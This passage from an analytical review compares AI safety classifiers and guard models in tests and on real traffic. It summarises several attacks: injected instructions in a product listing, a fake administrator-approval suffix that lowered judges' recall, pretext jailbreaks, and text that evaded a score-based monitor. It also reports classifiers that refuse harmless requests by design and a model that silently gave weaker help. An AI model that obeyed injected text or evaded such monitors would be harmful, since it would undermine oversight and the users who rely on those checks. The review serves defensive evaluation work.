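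Fomin compared the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC fell 8.4 percentage points, from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with datasets left out, so the probe misranked about 9% of such pairs instead of 0.4%. For probes on three other language models, AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

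The base rate can't have caused this, because AUC doesn't depend on it. The pooled figure may exaggerate the loss, though, because it combines scores from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, comparing prompts across the two adds ranking errors that neither would make alone.

Six datasets came with their own test split, which allows a comparison for each. In the table, "familiar" means the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset.

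| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, left out | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two datasets that each contain a single class show that both kinds of error increased. On Mosscap, which contains only attacks, the share that the probe missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which contains only harmless business emails, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

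The small loss on Safeguard is more convincing evidence than the one on Deepset that a probe can work on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Safeguard's test split has 2,060 prompts, while Deepset's has only 116, so Deepset's 2.5-point loss amounts to about three prompts. The probe may have done well on Safeguard because some of the other 16 datasets contain similar prompts.

Results on a left-out dataset were also hard to predict from one language model to another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of indirect injections, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation.

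### Features tied to particular datasets

To see what a probe relies on, Fomin trained another version on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a model that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin then measured how much of a feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

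r_j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w_j(without i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j in the full classifier, and w_j(without i) is its weight after retraining without dataset i. A feature that keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is missing has an r_j close to 1. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if removing a single dataset could cut its weight by at least half. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14, or 28%, were shortcuts. The share ranges from 14% with a cutoff at an r_j of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. On Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, it was 44% at the original cutoff.

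These features alone do not explain the lower AUC. When Fomin removed all 14, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's dataset and removed them before training the probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions barely changed it. Some of the information that identified the dataset evidently also helped the probe identify attacks. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including giving some training examples more weight, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

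### Attacks outside a classifier's intended task

Fomin also ran three classifiers that had not been trained on this collection. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard are Meta's detectors for attacks and harmful content, respectively, and the third was Llama-3.1-8B, instructed to judge each prompt. The table gives recall on two kinds of attack and the FPR over all harmless prompts. The last two rows are for Fomin's own probe on left-out datasets.

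| Classifier | Harmful requests | Indirect injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 85.8% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 69.7% | 66.7% | 6.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 64.7% | 53.1% | 3.7% |

The three outside classifiers caught between 7% and 37% of the indirect injections. This recall is low, but it doesn't represent a drop from an earlier score on the same task. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content, and an injected instruction may contain none. In one of Fomin's examples, a laptop listing includes a polite request to email the user's search history to a stranger.

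The judge's 7% also depends on how Fomin worded its instruction. In a separate test of four versions, recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and the FPR from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version with the highest recall flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so it would be useless for an agent that reads email.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reports a similar difference for Llama Guard 3. The classifier flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of 60 agent actions and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable ones. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary tasks. Since the false-positive rates are nearly equal, a stricter threshold cannot explain the lower recall.

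The AgentDojo set has only 35 injected instructions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%. The test also gave Llama Guard only the text of each instruction and not its source, though the same request can be legitimate from a user and an attack from a web page.

Ray tested whether this context matters to other models, using 123 pairs in which the action and wording were identical and only the source of the instruction differed. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest. Missing information may therefore explain some of the missed injections, but a classifier also has to be able to use that information.

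A detector can fail a test completely because it was designed for a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, and attributes the difference to memorised training data. But ProtectAI's detector is designed to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's behaviours are mostly plain harmful requests. Fomin found that the detector also caught none of the plain harmful requests in the larger collection, so it could have scored zero on JailbreakBench without having memorised anything.

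### Newly written attacks on guard models

The largest published drop in accuracy is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones. Its overall accuracy of 85.3% is the wrong baseline for measuring the drop because it includes the new prompts.

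Most of the new attacks used a professional pretext. In one, the sender claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into a company's vendor database. Young wrote the prompts to get past the guards, so they are probably harder to detect than the average unfamiliar attack.

The two groups also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which make up only 10 of the 145 new prompts but about 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that passes nearly everything will therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate of recall in each group. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

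| Guard model | Accuracy, public to new | Estimated recall, public to new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% to 33.8% | 90–91% to 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% to 41.5% | 84–85% to 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% to 46.9% | 82–83% to 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% to 24.8% | 21–22% to 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% to 49.7% | 49–51% to 46–53% |

These estimates assume 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts. The sources Young lists total 100 more prompts than that, but this split reproduces the published overall accuracies.

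Qwen3Guard's loss is real and very large. Almost all of Llama Guard 3 8B's apparent 26-point loss comes from the mix of prompts, because its recall was already low on the public attacks. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost the least accuracy, 6.5 points, and little or no recall, but it was still a weak classifier that missed about half the attacks in both groups.

Young suggests that some guard models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the result does not prove it. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in difficulty and style. A tester would need new attacks about as hard as the old ones to separate these causes.

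Ray isolated the effect of wording more cleanly by adding the same 16-token suffix to all 35 injected instructions from AgentDojo. The suffix claimed that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 language models tested as judges. Results for the other three were inconclusive. The attacks were otherwise identical, so the suffix must have caused the extra misses.

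### What a change of dataset can measure

All these experiments replace one curated collection with another. They can show that a classifier's performance depends on the source of its test data, but the size of the drop depends on which collections the researchers chose. None of them estimates how the classifier would perform on a particular company's traffic.

The harmless prompts in Fomin's collection show how much the choice matters. When Fomin left out each source in turn, the probe had these false-positive rates:

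| Left-out source of harmless prompts | FPR |
|---|---|
| Dolly, general questions and instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca, instructions | 2.0% |
| softAge, user requests | 4.9% |
| 10k_prompts, mixed requests | 7.6% |
| Enron, business emails | 17.4% |

The emails make up 24% of these prompts but cause 63% of the false alarms. The overall false-alarm rate of 6.8% would therefore be an overestimate for a service whose traffic resembled Dolly and an underestimate for an agent that mainly processed email. Fomin acknowledges that leave-one-dataset-out results can overstate or understate a classifier's performance in production if the datasets do not resemble production traffic.

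WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, varies even more. It wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless prompts in Young's test, nearly all of which came from ordinary conversations. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that it flagged 75% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The same paper shows that the choice of threshold can partly explain a poor result on unfamiliar data. The researchers tested guard models on whether a described situation complied with a regulation, a task far from their usual one. F1 was very low at the original thresholds but rose to between 0.54 and 0.80 after the researchers set new ones using labelled examples from the new task. The guards could still rank the cases to some extent, but an operator would need labels from the new task to use that ability.

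### Updating the model that a probe reads

A probe can also start to fail when the prompts stay the same, because it reads the activations of a language model that the developer may later update. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied 16 updates to public models. They trained a probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the new version. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

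The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell by at least half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUC barely changed in any of them. These are the two most extreme cases:

| Update | FPR | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | down by about 95% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

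AUC depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. With the first update, precision at a base rate of 0.1% would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%, even though recall doubled. An operator would probably notice, because the classifier would suddenly flag about 15% of traffic. The second failure is easier to overlook, since a drop in flags could also mean that fewer people were attempting misuse.

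The first half of the study had worse results than many operators should expect. The FPR at least doubled in eight of its nine comparisons, but all started from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions as a chatbot does. The nine comparisons in the second half mostly involved updates to models that already had this training, and six stayed within the limits. Shire and Kim caution that the two halves also differ in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

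In the nine comparisons of the first half, Shire and Kim corrected the FPR by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. On other harmless prompts, the average FPR returned to 0.98–1.02 times its target. This required no new labels, but it did not always restore recall. After the worst update, recall was 35.1% at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% originally.

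The stored prompts need protection too. With 1,000 of them and a target of 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts that the probe scored especially high, the threshold rose so far that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Detecting a shift without labels

An operator who can't label traffic quickly could watch for a change in the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four safety classifiers. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of a new type, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, at any threshold, between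 the shares of early and recent scores that fall below it. For example, if 95% of the early scores but only 70% of the recent ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25.

Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, window size and random seed. The monitor passed in 694 of them (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise the alarm. It never missed a switch completely, and all 106 failures involved a false alarm before the switch or on the unchanged stream.

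The task was much easier than detecting a change in real traffic, because the streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a smaller change, the monitor detected the shift in 80% of streams only when about 20% of the prompts were of the new type. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. An increase in attacks from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic would be far below either limit.

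Changes in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the original harmless prompts with a mixture from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Shire and Kim had a similar problem with the same statistic. It detected 97% of the cases where an update had seriously changed a probe's FPR, but also raised an alarm in 46% of the cases where it had not. Their more successful check estimated the FPR itself from the scores of stored harmless prompts. It detected 92% of the serious changes and raised a false alarm in 10% of the other cases.

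A monitor that uses only a classifier's scores is especially likely to miss attacks designed to lower them. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe, and the monitor on that classifier failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 still gave most of the prompts high scores, but a monitor on its scores raised a valid alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. Because all the runs reused the same 22 prompts, they only roughly indicate how often a second classifier would help.

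## AI safety classifiers on deployment traffic

Testing a classifier on a different curated dataset cannot show how it will perform on a company's own users. A few developers have published figures from real traffic, and Anthropic's are the most complete. Its classifiers refused a smaller share of production traffic than of a public collection of conversations, so false alarms were no worse in use than in the test. The figures are much less informative about missed attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained.

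### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes safety classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. One classifier screens the user's prompt, and another screens the response as the model generates it.

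The paper covers three versions of the system, and its best-known results come from different ones.

| Version | Topic | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | Test against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% of traffic | Over 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which people tried to defeat the system |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% | Prompts saved from the earlier red-teaming |
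| Improved version, narrower topic | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Over 95% of held-out attacks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |

The red-teamers submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype they attacked, however, refused almost half of ordinary traffic. Human red-teamers did not test the version with the 0.38% figure, so the paper does not show that one system achieved both that figure and the red-teaming result.

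Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. On WildChat, a public set of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false alarms on multi-turn conversations, and the whole system could wrongly refuse at most 5% of single questions. On OR-Bench, the collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points. These are upper limits, not measured rates, so they can't show how much the false-alarm rate changed between WildChat and Claude.ai.

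The 0.38% comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations by free and paying users, so it is about 19 extra refusals. Treating these as a simple count gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so it did not affect all users equally.

The 95% block rate has a weakness too. All 5,681 held-out attacks are variations on the same ten questions, so they vary much less than one would expect from so many attacks.

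### Four later systems with thresholds set on WildChat

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor, gives a traffic figure and a red-team result for each of four systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also explain how they set the thresholds for three of the systems.

| System | How the threshold was set | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
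| Exchange classifier, which reads prompt and response together | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Second stage: to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. First stage: to flag the vast majority of internal red-team examples | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a probe and classifier combined | Not stated | 0.050% |

The first three rates come from the first week after each system went live. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

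The comparison is cleanest for the first two systems, which refused 0.1% of WildChat but only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The public dataset therefore overstated how often they would interrupt users. The cascade refuses only when both stages flag the exchange, so the whole cascade may have refused less than 0.1% of WildChat, and part of the difference between 0.1% and 0.036% could come from the first stage. The final system cannot be compared because its threshold rule is unknown.

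WildChat probably predicted the rate fairly well because it consists of real conversations. The actual rate was lower than predicted, which users would prefer. But an operator willing to refuse 0.1% of traffic could have set a lower threshold and caught more attacks, since the actual rate was only 0.038%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Little of that fall came from the new design, because the older design, with separate prompt and response classifiers, refused only 0.073% when its threshold was set on WildChat. The 0.38% also covers only chemical weapons, while the later systems cover all CBRN weapons, for which the earlier rate was 1.74%.

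In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05% of traffic. So more than 99% of the probe's flags did not lead to a refusal.

### Flag rates and the rarity of harmful use

A refusal rate on unlabelled traffic is a flag rate, which mixes correct and mistaken flags:

flag rate = p · recall + (1 − p) · FPR

Here p is again the base rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the FPR, so the FPR can't exceed the flag rate as long as the classifier flags harmful items at a higher rate than harmless ones. The final system's FPR is therefore at most 0.05%, which is excellent by the standards of the public benchmarks.

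The system flags about 500 of every million exchanges, but its precision, the share of those flags that are correct, could still be almost anything. The table gives the precision at several assumed base rates.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 100 | 18% | 10% |
| 400 | 72% | 40% |

Anthropic would need people to review a sample of the flagged exchanges to find out which row applies, and the paper reports no such review.

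The same formula gives an upper limit on the base rate of harmful use. Correct flags can't outnumber all flags, so the base rate is at most the flag rate divided by recall. If the final system catches 90% of harmful CBRN exchanges, they make up at most 0.056% of traffic. The limit rises to 0.1% if the system catches 50% of them, and to 0.5% if it catches 10%. The true share could be far lower. These limits are consistent with the negligible share that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed.

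Even the ceiling of 0.056% is about a twentieth of the 1.1% phishing rate in the filtered stream that Google's blocklist classifier screened, so an AI safety classifier with the same recall and false positive rate would have much lower precision.

### Red-team results in place of recall

Anthropic measured resistance to attack through paid red-teaming. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions. They divided the number of these attacks by the number of queries the red-teamers sent.

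| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, which is weak evidence for a ranking. If vulnerabilities are found independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries, which overlaps with the oldest design's interval of about 0.010 to 0.032.

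These rates do not measure recall either, because a red-teamer may send thousands of queries while working towards one successful attack, and many of those queries would fail against any system. The result also depends on who is attacking. No one in the paid programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that drew fully detailed answers to every target question, but experts outside the programme found attacks that worked across the target questions.

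Tests on stored attacks give something closer to a miss rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested probes on about 7,000 earlier red-team exchanges, with the threshold again set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. With the best probe, about 1.4% of the exchanges produced a harmful answer that the probe did not flag. But the attackers had developed those exchanges against other systems and could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

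In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ranked classifiers by their recall at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The final system's false-positive rate is at most 0.05%, and a classifier that does well in the higher range could still lose much of its recall at such a low rate.

People who misuse a chatbot may be less skilled than paid red-teamers, so recall on traffic may be higher than red-teaming suggests. They may also ask about things that the eight target questions do not cover. A low flag rate can't show what recall on traffic is, because a classifier that missed every real attack would also have a low flag rate.

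### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. They took the harmless training traffic from one Google product and the harmless test traffic from another, and the test used only coding requests, so users and topics changed realistically between training and testing.

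The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge each prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most. The selected probe applies these weights within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result from any window as its score.

| Test set | Attention probe | Attention probe also trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
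|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | | |
| Short coding prompts, partly from traffic | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long prompts built from coding traffic | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short prompts | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
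| Conversations with several turns | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

False alarms were about 10 to 50 times as common on cybersecurity questions as on short coding prompts. A benchmark of cybersecurity questions would greatly overstate how often the probes interrupt ordinary users, though it would be a reasonable guide for security professionals.

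A test set without long prompts would have missed failures in two classifier designs. The plain attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long prompts, because the harmful passage had little influence on a score computed over the whole text. Another design caught every attack in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 1.1% of the short ones.

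The long prompts are an extreme case. Kramár and colleagues made them by adding whole code repositories to short requests, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The loss on prompts of ordinary length would presumably be smaller. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost. The selected probe had a miss rate of 3.0% without such training.

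Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, and the selected probe caught 91.4% of them, as it did with short attacks in the tests, only about 12% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. A cascade that passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors in the tests than the selected probe alone, but the margins of error were wide. The main results do not include a flag rate from live use, so they can't show whether the deployed probes behave as they did in the tests.

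### Deliberate false alarms on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that flag many harmless requests by design. When one flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

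This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.05% for the final CBRN system, because it covers more topics and counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 0.26% chance per request would produce at least one flag in 5% of sessions. The rate per request would be higher if flags tended to cluster in the same sessions.

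Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. This safety margin was much larger than at any earlier launch, so an attacker who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only low-risk material. High false-alarm rates under such a policy are not evidence that the classifiers performed worse on real traffic than in tests.

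The same announcement describes an attack that researchers at Amazon found after release. They bypassed the safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged this a minor case because weaker models could find the same flaws. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

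The company began with an even wider margin for biology, blocking almost every query. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Most of the requests that had triggered the old classifier were therefore ones Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. The company verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no recall figure, so the increase in missed attacks, if any, is unknown.

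Users could see these interventions and complain about them, but Fable 5 also gave weaker help with requests about developing frontier AI without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The figure measures how often people ask about a restricted subject, not how often they intend harm. Hidden interventions also deprive the developer of useful labels, because users can't report a false alarm they don't notice.

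Published tests of Fable 5's defences mostly measure how well they stop attacks. According to SC Media, the safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when the tester did not try to evade them. In automated red-teaming, 5.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of these tasks were simple and did not represent real cyber use.

Outside testers have had trouble adding to this evidence. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so a result may soon be out of date.

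For its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, Anthropic has since begun to consider signals of how far it can trust an account, as well as the text of a request, in order to block fewer legitimate requests. If harmful use is ten times rarer among trusted accounts, the odds that a flag on one of them is correct are about a tenth of the usual odds, which justifies a higher threshold.

### A guardrail retrained on its own failures

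The Chinese security company Sangfor retrains its safety classifier whenever staff confirm a new kind of failure in customer traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes six rounds of this process between April and June 2026. In each round, language models generated about 4,000 examples of the new threat and of similar harmless requests. The system kept the examples that were hard for the current classifier, along with some easier ones, and trained a new version.

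The table gives F1 in per cent. The last column shows the best result among eight static guard models, which nobody had updated for these threats.

| Threat | Original version | Just before its update | Just after its update | Best static guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.4 |
| False claims about national territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 27.1 |
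| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 86.6 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

Each update fixed the problem it was aimed at, and later updates did not undo the gain. But the updates gave limited protection against new attacks, so a classifier that is up to date on every known attack can still do badly on the next one. After five rounds of updates, the classifier scored only 68.7 on requests disguised as mathematics, and it needed a sixth round to reach 97.0.

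The "before" scores probably understate how well Sangfor's classifier performed, because Ming and colleagues built the test sets mainly from attacks it had missed and harmless requests it had wrongly flagged, rather than from an ordinary sample of such requests. The "after" scores may be slightly too high, because the system appears to have used the same scores to decide whether a new version needed further training.

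Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three sets of published attacks. These sets contain no harmless items, so precision is always 100%, and recall can be calculated as F1 / (2 − F1). Between the original version and the last, recall rose from 60% to 89% on attacks in classical Chinese, from 70% to 94% on role-play attacks and from 56% to 86% on attacks disguised as logic. The improvement therefore extends beyond Sangfor's own traffic.

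The comparison with static guard models is less fair. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates. A foreign guard model may have no rule against false claims about territory, in which case its low score reflects a different definition of harm. Language also matters, since some of the guard models were designed mainly for English.

The F1 scores also do not predict precision in use, because between 45% and 70% of the items in the six main test sets are harmful. After its update, the gambling classifier had 98.9% recall and a false positive rate of 1.5%. If one request in 1,000 were for help with gambling, those rates would give a precision of only about 6%. Actual precision could well be higher, because the harmless test items were unusually hard to classify.

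Sangfor's classifier performed about the same as before on six general benchmarks. On one of them, its score went from 77.0 to 76.8. That benchmark comes from Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI, whose *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) was an early account of building a moderation system for real traffic, including a procedure for finding rare kinds of harmful content to label.

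Speed is the clearest practical gain. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, missing an attack in a language with little training data. These counts include only threats that someone noticed. Sangfor looks for clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations and collects reports from customers and its own security staff, but a rare attack that resembles ordinary traffic could still go unnoticed.

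The table below sets the benchmark and traffic figures side by side.

| System | Benchmark figure | Traffic figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, chemical weapons (Sharma and colleagues) | Over 95% of held-out attacks blocked | 0.38 percentage points more refusals in 5,000 conversations | Human red-teaming of this version; precision |
| Three later versions, CBRN weapons (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) | Thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat; for the cascade, this applies to the second stage alone | 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% refused | Precision; recall on real attacks |
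| Final version, CBRN weapons (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 red-team queries | 0.05% flagged in a month of shadow deployment | The threshold rule; precision; recall on real attacks |
| Selected Gemini probe, cyberattacks (Kramár and colleagues) | 8.6% of short attacks and 26.3% of multi-turn attacks missed | 0.7% false alarms on short coding prompts, partly sampled from traffic | Flag rate, precision and recall in live use |
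| Claude Fable 5 safeguards (Anthropic; SC Media) | All offensive cyber tasks blocked without evasion; 5.4% attack success in automated red-teaming | Triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions | A matching benchmark rate for false alarms; the share of flags that were mistaken |
| Sangfor's self-updating classifier (Ming and colleagues) | F1 of 96.7 to 99.2 after each update, on sets that were 45% to 70% harmful | 14 of 15 confirmed threats resolved in two months | Flag rate and precision on all traffic; threats that nobody noticed |

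## How far the phishing record carries over to AI classifiers

The published traffic figures for AI safety classifiers include almost nothing on recall or precision, so any forecast of how these classifiers perform in use still rests partly on analogy. The analogy with phishing amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Phishing detectors did much worse in use than in tests.
2. Unrealistic base rates and biased samples caused the gaps.
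3. Benchmarks for AI safety classifiers have the same two faults.
4. Nothing else about AI safety classifiers makes up for those faults.

If all four premises are true, AI classifiers that developers validate on benchmarks should also do much worse in use. Each premise needs some qualification, which the objections and replies below provide.

| Premise | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing gaps were large | Google's blocklist classifier lost only about three percentage points of recall. | Google tested on its own stream. Detectors that learned from convenient collections did much worse: StackModel wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless pages in one live test. |
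| Base rates and sampling caused them | Attackers also changed their pages, and some detectors cover only part of the problem. PhishIntention, for example, passes pages that do not lead to a request for credentials. | A lower base rate alone cut the precision of GTE, the best detector in the tests by Dalton and colleagues, by a factor of eleven. Attackers who adapt make the forecast worse, not better. |
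| AI benchmarks share these faults | Anthropic set thresholds on WildChat, a set of real conversations, and its classifiers then refused less traffic than expected. | WildChat helps to predict false alarms. Recall figures still come from attacks that researchers collected or paid for. |
| Nothing offsets them | An AI provider can tune on its own traffic and check each flag a second time. | Google does both for phishing. Neither step finds the attacks that the first classifier missed. |

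An AI provider that trains and tests a safety classifier on its own traffic is in Google's position. A company that downloads a guard model and trusts its published scores is closer to someone who installs a phishing detector from an academic paper, because the model's developer has never seen that company's traffic. The phishing record is therefore a stronger warning for companies that download guard models than for providers that train and test on their own traffic.

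### Malware detection as a second precedent

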